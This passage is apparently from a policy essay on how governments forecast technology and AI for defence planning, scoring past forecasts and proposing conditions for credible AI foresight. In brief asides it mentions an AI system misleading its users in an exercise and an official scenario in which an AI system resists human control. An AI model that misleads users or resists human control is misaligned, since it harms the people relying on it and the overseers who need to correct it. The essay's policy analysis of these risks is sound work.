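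The vocabulary has since become more confusing. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, whose head sits on the steering committee, became the Super Intelligence Office. Official wording is therefore an unreliable signpost, since a Pentagon report that "super intelligence" now helps commanders might refer to an ordinary chatbot.

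Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June showing that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, and nothing public since then seems to have settled the question. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to junior officials who write an acceptable report and postpone the difficult disagreements. They also note that the committee does not have to produce anything in its last 11 months, when it could be putting its findings into practice.

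Sustained interest from even one legislator might help. On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). According to Basumallik and colleagues, he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

The Pentagon's existing arrangements for AI oversight are not encouraging. The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommends that the Pentagon's AI office define roles and meeting frequency for its forum on such issues. A steering committee that depends on the same department for staff could easily have the same trouble.

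The Pentagon can act quickly when its leaders want to. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in autumn 2026 and the project's leaders issued guidance with near-term deadlines exactly two months later. He did not have to wait for the next defence strategy. But the 2026 strategy stated no assumption about autonomous weapons that Congress could compare with the new plan, so legislators have to judge the change without knowing which expectation, if any, failed.

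### The cost of changing course

Frequent revision can be very expensive and can damage relations with allies. In 2016, Australia chose a French company to design 12 conventional submarines. It cancelled the project in 2021 in favour of nuclear-powered boats from the United States and Britain. The abandoned programme cost about A$3.4 billion, including a settlement with the company, and France recalled its ambassador. The new choice may well be better for a country that no longer expects ten years of warning, but Australia could not afford to make such a change every two years.

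Submarines and aircraft often serve for 30 years or more. A shipyard can't recruit and train skilled workers for an order that may be cancelled at the next review, and a supplier that fears cancellation will charge more. Allies plan bases, stocks and their own purchases around one another's promises. If a government rewrote its strategy every year, its allies would struggle to tell a routine adjustment from a retreat. Frequent reviews also keep officials busy drafting and give interest groups a chance to reopen arguments they lost.

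Revising too readily can also mean reacting to noise. A ministry that redesigned its headquarters whenever an AI won 6 games out of 10 would often be reacting to luck.

These are strong arguments against constantly rewriting plans, but much weaker ones against regularly checking the assumptions behind them. A committee could examine its signposts every three months and usually change nothing. When it did recommend a change, the government could start with whatever is cheapest to alter. A warship's hull may have to last for decades, but engineers can update the ship's software in months if the original contract left room for more computing power and allowed another supplier to do the work. Such flexibility costs extra at the start, so it is worth buying mainly where the underlying assumption looks vulnerable.

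Promises to defend an ally should probably change least, since their value depends on their reliability. Rules on how much authority AI has in a headquarters should be much easier to change, whether to expand that authority or reduce it. An officer who finds in an exercise that an AI system misleads its users needs the power to withdraw it that day, without waiting for the next strategy.

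## How earlier forecasts and framings have aged

Governments have used these devices for decades, so older documents offer some guide to which of them work. A reader can judge a past statement by whether events contradicted it and whether it led anyone to make preparations that later proved useful.

A vague forecast can avoid being wrong without helping anyone plan. Nothing could contradict a claim that new technology will bring both opportunities and risks, but no official could use it to decide what equipment to order. A wrong forecast can still be useful. If a government expects a flu pandemic in 2012 and stockpiles masks, the masks may save lives when a different virus arrives in 2015. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an American study of forecasting methods, likewise treats accuracy as desirable but not always necessary for a forecast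 to succeed.

Neither test is easy to apply fairly. A warning that people heed may prevent the event and then look like a false alarm. Hindsight also makes past events seem more predictable than they were. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results were. When the students were later asked to recall their answers, many overstated the odds they had given to events that had since happened. Finally, the cases described here are well known, partly because some of them ended badly, so they can show how a way of writing about the future fails but not how often it does.

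### Studies that score technology forecasts

Researchers avoid some of these problems when they use a fixed sample of forecasts and a fixed scoring rule. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores predictions about ground warfare that officers, analysts, a journalist and a novelist published in the 1990s. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examines which forecasting methods are most accurate. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) revisits a famous list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon grades his own book from 2000.

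| Study | Sample | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from five sources | 20–30 years, mostly to 2020 | A tested system existed, anywhere in the world, by 2020; partial credit allowed | Average of 0.76 out of 1 |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that gave a year | Mostly short; those over 20 years left out | The event came within 30% of the horizon, either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
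| Albright | 100 innovations called "very likely" in 1967 | 33 years | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% in computers and communications |
| O'Hanlon | 29 military technologies | 20 years | His rating in 2018 matched his rating in 2000 | 19 of 29 |

The scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 0.76 and 14%. For a 1996 forecast that a weapon would arrive in 2020, Fye and colleagues would accept an arrival between about 2013 and 2027, while Kott and Perconti would accept any date up to 2020. Kott and Perconti would therefore count the forecast as a complete success if the weapon went on sale in 2001, even though an army that had planned to face it in 2020 could have faced it 19 years early.

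The score of 0.76 also depends on the kind of statement judged. Kott and Perconti first threw out statements that were too vague to judge, such as one about the growing role of information. They also deleted conditions like "if research goes well", which turned cautious predictions into unconditional ones. Ten senior US Army scientists then made 637 judgements, most of them a plain yes or no. Most sentences about technology in a national security strategy would have been excluded from this sample. The score is therefore decent evidence that specialists can foresee particular systems, but very little evidence about the statements in strategy documents.

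A more serious limit, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Statisticians separate the two kinds of success:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predicted and happened}}{\text{predicted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{predicted and happened}}{\text{happened}}$$

The score of 0.76 is a precision, meaning that about 62 of the 81 statements were successes. It doesn't measure recall, the share of important technologies that were forecast. If another 62 important technologies had appeared without warning (an invented figure), recall would be only 50%. Recall matters to a defence ministry because what it fears most is being surprised by a technology that nobody forecast.

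The Army's assessors gave statements about cyber and electronic warfare a score of 0.94, close to the best of any category. Yet O'Hanlon, whose book supplied more of the 81 statements than any other source, considers the growth of cyber vulnerability perhaps the most consequential development of the period, and one he did not adequately anticipate. He had expected computers to get much better, but not that armed forces would build them into everything and leave so many openings for an attacker.

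Both longer-range studies found that forecasters did better on information technology than on physical equipment. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for sensing, command and cyber systems and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggested that forecasters could extend trends in computing's cost and performance, which were already steady by 1967. That is mildly encouraging for AI, which also has measurable trends. But extending a trend in computing power is much easier than predicting its consequences, as the cyber example shows.

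Kahn and Wiener's list also suggests caution about confident wording. Fewer than half of the innovations they called "very likely" happened on time, whereas the term means 80–95% on today's American intelligence scale. Fye and colleagues found that, of nine features of a forecast, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered shorter periods.

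For his 2000 book, O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, used basic physics, engineering papers and interviews at weapons laboratories to rate how fast different technologies would advance by 2020. He expected revolutionary change in 2 fields, high change in 8 and moderate change in 19. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) calls the general thrust of these estimates mostly correct.

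In 2018, O'Hanlon revised all eight of the "high" ratings he had given in 2000, lowering seven to moderate and raising one, robotics, to revolutionary. By his 2018 ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies made only moderate progress, so a forecast of "moderate" for every technology would have been right 24 times, compared with his 19. But that forecast would have missed the only three revolutions, in computer hardware, computer software and robotics, and O'Hanlon predicted two of them. Counting correct ratings therefore favors cautious forecasts, even though predicting the few exceptions is most useful to planners.

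He gave two reasons for the misses. He had studied technologies one at a time, and so underestimated what would happen when small, cheap computers were combined with aircraft, sensors and radio links. He had also not foreseen how quickly the wars after 2001 would push American forces to use armed drones. The first reason bears on current planning, because most strategy documents still discuss AI, biotechnology and quantum technology one at a time, in a paragraph each.

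### A dated forecast: the attack expected by 2013

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, created by Congress, published *World at Risk*. The report's summary begins with an unusually clear prediction that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commissioners had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts over six months. They thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one, and did not study chemical or radiological weapons.

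The commission's forecast of a better-than-even chance over five years implies a risk of at least 13% a year. The best-known biological attacks of the previous 25 years were a cult's salmonella poisoning of salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Two attacks in 25 years is a rate of 8% a year, or about a one-in-three chance over five years. The forecast was therefore high but not absurd, if small attacks counted and the danger was growing, as the commission believed.

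Mauroni (2014) found in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* that the deadline had passed with no such attack anywhere in the world, only hoaxes with harmless powder and a few failed attempts to use the poison ricin.

One quiet period does not refute a probability of just over a half, but it should lower confidence in the people who gave it. Suppose an official in 2008 had thought it equally likely that the commission was right, with a true chance of 60%, or that its critics were right, with a chance of 5%. After five years without an attack, the probability that the commission had been right would be

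$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

The commission's forecast applied only if the world failed to act decisively, but its later work makes it hard to credit the years without an attack to such action. In January 2010, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast. It also graded the American government in 17 areas and gave an "F" for failing to build a rapid response to bioterrorism, according to a press report reprinted by the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2010). Mauroni also doubted that policy deserved the credit. He wrote that American attacks on al-Qaeda may have disrupted its plans, or that such groups may never have been very interested or capable.

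On the second test, the date seems to have brought publicity but little else. The commission made sensible recommendations, including tighter oversight of high-containment laboratories and better methods for tracing the source of an attack. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the prediction drew more attention and criticism than the recommendations did. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reports that several experts at a counterterrorism conference questioned whether the risk was so high. By 2014 Mauroni wanted officials to stop warning of an attack "within the next five years", because such statements were no longer bringing money or attention.

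The forecast had one advantage over vaguer warnings because anyone could check it in January 2014. Its failure has not stopped governments from making similar forecasts. In its Integrated Review of March 2021, a strategy for security, defence and foreign policy, the British government judged it "likely" that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. On the British yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Nobody can check that forecast for another four years unless such an attack happens sooner.

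### Named hazards: two governments that expected a pandemic

The French government's *Défense et sécurité nationale* (2008), a defence white paper, called a pandemic plausible within fifteen years and gave it a medium probability. It described a pandemic that would come in several waves over a few weeks to a few months, and warned that it could disrupt the normal working of national life and institutions. COVID-19 reached France in the twelfth year, so the forecast held up on timing.

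The white paper also called for exercises, early public information and national stocks matched to the main health risks. It proposed a European agency to prepare for health emergencies and hold shared stocks of medicines. The European Union created a roughly similar body in September 2021, 13 years later and well into the pandemic.

France did have a large stock of masks. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a questioner recalled that an October 2018 audit had found 613 million masks from 2003–2005 to be unusable. That left about 100 million, or roughly one and a half per person, while experts had advised a stock of a billion. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pénurie de masques* reports that a Senate inquiry concluded the head of the government's health directorate knew of the shortfall in 2018, chose not to rebuild the stock, and did not tell the minister.

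An earlier false alarm may have contributed. According to a study published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, French planners had prepared since 2004 for H5N1 bird flu, but the 2009 pandemic was H1N1 swine flu. It was also much milder than people had feared. The government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, used only a small part of them, and was fiercely criticised for waste. After that, officials had little reason to spend heavily on masks that might also expire unused.

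Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) write in *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ*, the summary of the French Senate's Covid-19 inquiry, that apart from a few warnings, a crisis on this scale had previously existed only in books. This is too lenient, because one of those warnings was in the state's own white paper. The government had foreseen the hazard and bought equipment for it, but then failed to maintain that equipment.

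The British case went wrong in a different way. The UK government (2010) placed an influenza pandemic in the top tier of risks in its national security strategy and said there was a "high probability" of another one. It thought up to half the population might catch the disease and between 50,000 and 750,000 might die. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) ranked pandemic disease above every other risk on its chart. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, which is within the range, although lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down.

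However, the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, not influenza. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2024) found that Britain was ill prepared, although many people in 2019 had considered it one of the best-prepared countries in the world. In a statement, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) said that the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was outdated and that nobody had properly tested it. Ministers neither applied nor adapted it when the pandemic came. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports the inquiry's verdict that officials had prepared for the "wrong pandemic".

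Because the 2011 strategy planned for flu, it assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading once it had arrived, which left little reason to build large-scale testing and contact tracing. Officials did list new infectious diseases other than flu as a separate risk, but the 2017 risk register put the plausible worst case at about 100 deaths. After 38 people died in a 2015 outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, South Korea changed its law so that companies could get new tests approved quickly. In early 2020 it was testing widely within weeks of its first Covid-19 case.

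British planners prepared for one cause of a disaster and neglected other causes with similar effects. Governments later made the same mistake by treating quantum computers as the only threat to encryption.

Lists of hazards also pass the first test fairly easily. The 2010 strategy named 15 types of priority risk. If each had an independent 20% chance of happening over some period, the chance of at least one happening would be 96%. Readers who remember only the pandemic will overrate the list, because it placed disruption to energy supplies or prices as a result of war in the lowest of its three tiers. In 2022 such a disruption cost the government tens of billions of pounds in help with household bills. The drafters had protected themselves by writing that the underlying risk assessment "is not a forecast".

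### Planning for capabilities instead of enemies

The Pentagon tried to avoid naming a specific hazard in its Quadrennial Defense Review of 30 September 2001. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to move from planning against particular threats to "capabilities-based" planning, which focuses more on how an enemy might fight than on who it might be or where. His officials had largely finished the text before the attacks of 11 September.

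The review's description of the world has aged well. It warned that enemies would rely on surprise, deception and unconventional methods, and al-Qaeda attacked this way before the Pentagon published it. One of the review's six main goals was for American forces to be able to fight in places where an enemy's missiles and other weapons were meant to keep them out. That is still the central military problem in a possible war with China over Taiwan.

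The record of preparation is poorer. The review called for a force that could defeat two aggressors in overlapping conflicts and, if necessary, replace one of their governments and occupy the country. Within two years the United States was occupying both Afghanistan and Iraq. It had the forces to overthrow their governments but was badly equipped for the insurgencies that followed. The Army and Marine Corps did not publish a new manual on fighting insurgents until December 2006, and the Pentagon began buying mine-resistant vehicles in large numbers only in 2007, although roadside bombs had been killing soldiers since 2003.

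This is partly because capabilities-based planning doesn't require anyone to say which enemy or war a weapon is for, so each service can justify what it already wanted by imagining an opponent it would suit. Australia's ten-year warning time, by contrast, gave critics a specific number to challenge. Capabilities-based planning is most useful for weapons that take decades to build, since nobody can know who the enemy will be by then, and least useful for planning the next five years.

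### The revolution in military affairs

In the early 1990s the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, concluded that information technology was probably starting a "revolution in military affairs". Pentagon leaders soon agreed that the armed forces had to transform, according to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* in Issues in Science and Technology. Supporters compared the change to the arrival of armoured warfare, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons between the 1930s and 1945.

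According to O'Hanlon, earlier forecasters started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and argued that rocketry, ground vehicles and bioengineering were starting to advance at a similar pace. Chips did keep improving, from roughly 10 million transistors in 2000 to more than a billion in 2015, but engines and armour made no comparable gains. Some enthusiasts expected sensors to make the oceans transparent, but faster computers don't change the fact that light and radio waves barely penetrate beyond 200 metres of water.

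Many supporters of the "revolution in military affairs" wanted to pay for research and new weapons by cutting overseas deployments, peacekeeping and troop numbers. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* explains that they would have spent less on preparing for the familiar threats from weaker opponents, those "posed by the likes of Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il". The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

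The Army tried to build one version of the idea through its Future Combat Systems programme, which was meant to replace heavy tanks with lighter vehicles that would survive by using a shared network to spot the enemy first. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, and the Army spent close to $20 billion on the whole programme. Nine years before the cancellation, O'Hanlon had found nothing in the trends in engines or armour to support such a vehicle.

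The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon’s Joint Vision 2020* calls the Pentagon's best-known plan from that period naive, and "a joke, one the military played on itself". The 2008 French white paper was more measured. It said that the high-technology revolutions expected in the 1980s and 1990s had not guaranteed success in managing crises, and that people remained the deciding factor. But on the same page it named biotechnology, nanoscience and intensive computing as possible causes of sudden change in what makes a good defence.

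That caution was wise, because part of the revolution did happen. Precision weapons and armed drones became common in war. In Ukraine since 2022, armies have used cheap drones to watch and strike much of the front line, which looks much like what the enthusiasts described. But this came some 25 years after they began to promise it, and it helps both sides. Most of them had set no date, so they could still say they were right. An army that had shrunk in 1998 to pay for the promised technology would have had too few soldiers for the wars it fought in the meantime.

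AI enthusiasts could repeat the error by assuming that robots, factories and shipyards will improve as fast as software. The comparison has limits, because AI can also do research in those fields, which faster chips alone could not.

### Global Trends: scenarios that came close

Beginning in 1997, the US National Intelligence Council published a long-range study called Global Trends every four or five years, timed for the start of a presidential term. Most editions contain scenarios, some written as letters or diaries from the future.

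Several scenarios in the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends reports closely resemble later events. The 2004 edition imagined a new caliphate that drew Muslims from many countries, and Islamic State declared one in 2014. The 2008 edition described a hurricane flooding New York, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. In the January 2017 edition, a fictional economist recalls "the global pandemic of 2023", which cut travel and slowed trade, as COVID-19 did in 2020.

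The pandemic warnings were the most persistent. In 2008 the council devoted a page to the possible emergence of a new, highly contagious respiratory disease. It considered bird flu the most likely cause but named the SARS coronavirus as another candidate. It expected such an outbreak to begin where many people live close to animals, as in parts of China. The 2012 edition listed a severe pandemic among the events that could most disrupt the world.

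These were scenarios rather than forecasts, and most of them did not happen. People naturally quote the ones that came close. Still, they show that a competent group using mostly public information could describe a coronavirus pandemic more than a decade before it happened.

There is little sign that the warnings changed what the government did. American officials handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced them. In October 2019, an international index of health security ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second. The most valuable American preparation was the coronavirus research prompted by SARS and MERS. It let scientists design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence, and it would probably have gone ahead without any scenario.

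The council has examined its own record, which few other official forecasters have done. For the 2012 edition, it commissioned a review of the previous four. The reviewers found that the earlier editions were usually right about the direction of change, with China rising and Russia declining, but tended to underestimate its speed, above all for China. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the group responsible for the series, saying that its draft of the next edition had violated analytic standards and served a political agenda.

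| Framing | Claim | What happened | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast (US commission, 2008) | A biological or nuclear terrorist attack is more likely than not by the end of 2013 | No attack | Publicity, but little visible effect |
| Named hazard (France, 2008) | A pandemic is plausible within 15 years | COVID-19 in the twelfth year | A large stock of masks, which officials let run down |
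| Named hazard (UK, 2010) | Another flu pandemic is highly probable and could be severe | A severe pandemic of another virus | An untested plan for the wrong disease |
| Capabilities without a named enemy (US, 2001) | Enemies will use surprise and unconventional methods | Largely borne out | Strong for invasion, weak for occupation |
| Promised transformation (US, 1990s) | Information technology will transform war | True of computers and robotics, much less of vehicles and most sensors | Useful drones and precision weapons; a costly failed vehicle programme |
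| Scenarios (US, 2004–2017) | Several possible futures, one with a global pandemic | Some came close | No clear link to any decision |

The last two columns show surprisingly little connection. The French white paper was right about the pandemic and the British strategy was nearly right, but both countries were short of what they needed in 2020. A forecast can start preparation, but keeping masks usable ten years later depends on budgets, inspections and officials who may never have read the forecast.

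### What older documents said about AI

Official statements about AI from before the current boom are rare and mostly short. The British government made one of the earliest in its 2010 strategy, writing that AI, advanced web applications and "possibly quantum computing" would "become mainstream in the next twenty years". AI became mainstream years early. The caution about quantum computing was justified, since quantum computers in 2026 are still specialised machines with few practical uses. The statement led to no particular action, and AI is not among the strategy's 15 priority risks.

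In July 2017, China's State Council planned to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs and lead the world in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These were aims more than forecasts, but they gave ministries and provinces funding priorities and deadlines. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the American leaders. China has therefore roughly met its 2025 goal, and the 2030 goal is still open.

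O'Hanlon was cautious about AI, as he had been about the earlier revolution. He wrote in 2018 that progress in computing, robotics and cyber weapons might extend to AI and make the next two decades "somewhat more revolutionary than the last two". O'Hanlon (2022) still expected faster change to reach AI in important ways. He was right about the direction, but "somewhat" looks too weak given the pace of AI progress that METR has measured since 2024.

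The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, was much less restrained. In its final report of March 2021, it warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, that China could overtake America in AI within a decade, and that AI would make cyberattacks more dangerous. It wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

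Its warning about cyberattacks has held up best. By the end of 2026, AI systems had found thousands of software flaws and helped expose weaknesses in encryption itself. The claim about China can't be fully judged until 2031. Whether the Pentagon was AI-ready in 2025 depends on the definition of "AI-ready". It had AI tools for choosing targets and was about to give chatbots to three million people, but a few months later the office overseeing responsible use was mostly empty.

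In a short passage on the longer term, the commission also advised the government to watch for leaps towards more general AI, which might bring new risks, and to invest in keeping such systems aligned with American goals and values. It gave no date or probability, but it identified the problem of alignment 20 months before ChatGPT's release, and more clearly than the Pentagon did in its AI strategy five years later.

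The commission differs from the other cases because its advice came as draft laws and budget figures. Congress funded domestic chip factories in 2022, and the Biden administration persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. The commission had recommended both. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment the commission had told Washington to seek. Other people were also pressing for some of these measures, so the commission cannot take all the credit. It also proposed raising federal spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, but spending came nowhere near that figure.

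In *Global Trends 2040*, also from March 2021, the National Intelligence Council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. This forecast was too vague to be easily proved wrong, and much of it had come true within six years. The report also briefly lists "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to life on a global scale. The council described such events as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. By the summer of 2026, the White House was naming AGI as a source of new threats, and British officials had published a scenario in which an AI system resists human control. The hazard has not occurred, but officials have moved towards taking it seriously well before 2040.

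Most of these authors foresaw the direction of AI progress but underestimated its speed. Recent scoring of AI forecasters shows the same pattern. None of them predicted that general-purpose chatbots, sold by private companies to the public, would become the main way AI reached soldiers, spies and criminals.

Britain's 2021 Integrated Review contained little forecasting about AI. It said that countries with a leading role in critical technologies would be at the forefront of global leadership, a claim that is difficult to disprove. It also said that Britain would choose, for each technology, whether to own it, develop it with partners or buy access. This simple rule has proved useful because the most advanced AI models now belong to foreign companies, and ministers have had to decide how much dependence to accept.

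The government updated the review on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The update announced a taskforce on the large models behind such systems. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Ministers had first presented the taskforce largely as a way to strengthen Britain's AI industry. It became useful for security because they changed its purpose within months, after seeing what the new models could do.

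## What would make a state's foresight on AI credible

The British taskforce could change direction quickly because its staff had tested the new models themselves. Its successor, the AI Security Institute, still tests the most capable models before their makers release them, as a minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December. Most official writing about the future of AI isn't based on this kind of first-hand testing. Readers of a confident paragraph about 2035 usually can't tell whether it came from laboratory tests, a supplier's presentation or an official's hunch.

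### Six conditions

A government's view of AI's future deserves more weight if it meets these conditions:

1. The authors state their assumptions. Critics could challenge Australia's ten years of warning because planners had written the number down.
2. They make some claims that people can later score as right or wrong, since nobody learns much from a forecast that fits every outcome.
3. They see evidence from inside AI companies, which often use their newest models for weeks or months before the public can.
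4. Neither their own budget nor anyone's sales depends on the answer.
5. A named official has to respond by a set date, even if the response is to do nothing.
6. They publish their past errors, so that readers know how far to trust the next forecast.

Armed forces have long produced forecasts that suit their budgets. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force's intelligence staff expected far more Soviet long-range missiles than the Army's or Navy's did. A large Soviet force was the best argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts could produce such an overestimate without lying, by resolving each doubtful case in the direction their service preferred.

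Commercial interests also affect the credibility of a state's foresight on AI. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she objected that he was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest, though she gave no example of a decision it had distorted. Such cases will recur because governments and AI companies recruit from the same small group of experts.

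Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, give an Australian example of foresight that was slow to inform decisions. Intelligence analysts had long seen that China was acting with more hostility than its diplomacy suggested. The departments responsible for relations with China were slow to absorb this, so ministers had to make security decisions in 2017 and 2018 without timely advice. Coyne and colleagues recommend quarterly briefings on combined risks for the cabinet's security committee, and an independent review of the system after two years. They also argue that better prediction alone cannot prevent surprise, because institutions are often too slow to use what they know. That is true, but governments still need forecasts when the remedy takes years. A ministry that does not expect a capability before 2040 is unlikely to start a ten-year training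 programme in 2026, however quickly it can make decisions.

In Britain, it may be unclear who should receive the forecast. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for which aspects of national security.

The British government already accepts most of these conditions in economics. Under a 2011 law, the independent Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the economy and the public finances, has a right to the government information it needs, and must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Chancellors have to write budgets around its figures. For years the office overestimated how quickly productivity would recover, and it reported these errors itself, so readers knew to treat its next productivity forecast with caution. An AI equivalent would be harder to run, because economists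 have decades of comparable data and the government holds much of what they need, whereas AI companies hold most of the useful data on AI.

The conditions also conflict with one another. A company that grants access can usually withdraw it, which gives forecasters a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Forecasters who report directly to ministers have more influence, but also more reason to avoid displeasing them.

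### Four current efforts compared

The table below applies the conditions to two official bodies' work, an international report and an assessment by a non-profit group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews the scientific evidence. It is the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and is backed by over 30 countries. Australia's *Strategic Science and Technology Outlook 2025* is the fourth in a series published every two years. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says its analysts scan for new technologies, combine them into possible uses and assess the military effects, looking 5 to 20 years ahead. The non-profit METR, whose measurements of AI progress appeared earlier, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

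| Condition | UK AI Security Institute | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Australia's Outlook 2025 | METR's study of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | For individual tests | Yes, with gaps in the evidence | Partly, through a shared scenario | Yes, with alternative analyses |
| Claims that can be scored | Mostly measures present abilities | Few | Timelines and readiness projections | A rate of progress, with a range |
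| Evidence inside companies | Early models, by consent | Mostly published research | None mentioned | Extensive, at one company |
| Independence | A government body that needs companies' goodwill | Writers control the text | Part of the defence department | No payment, but the company could redact |
| Link to decisions | Advises ministers, who need not reply | None, by design | Informs defence leaders | None |
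| Record of past errors | No regular public score | No regular public score | None mentioned | Too new |

None of the four meets all the conditions, and the last two rows are the weakest. The AI Security Institute comes closest to what a government needs because it has both early access and a direct route to ministers, but most of its published work measures what models can do now. With little extra work, it could turn those measurements into forecasts that legislators could check, such as the month when a model will complete a given cyberattack without help.

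The international report covers a very wide range of evidence, and governments that disagree about policy can all use it. They can agree to back it partly because it makes no policy recommendations. Its main weakness as foresight is that it relies on published research and takes months to write, so it will describe models that companies have already replaced.

Australia's defence scientists work backwards from military needs as well as forwards from new technologies, and they interview experts in industry and universities. The department describes this method in some detail but doesn't mention checking the projections in the three earlier editions against what happened. The shortest-range projections in the oldest editions should be reaching their target dates about now, so a first check would take little work.

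### Who has forecast AI well

A government that wants better forecasts has to decide whom to ask. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months.

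| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd, more bullish than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
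| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he could not tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores, which tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Officials could make the same mistake if they dismiss a new system because it scores 4% on a test of military planning.

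His comparison may count a single error several times, because one underlying trend drives most of these measures. A boom also makes optimists look good. If progress had stalled in 2025, the company leaders would have come last. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A defence ministry needs to predict both what AI can do and how fast institutions will adopt it, and forecasters who are good at one may not be good at the other.

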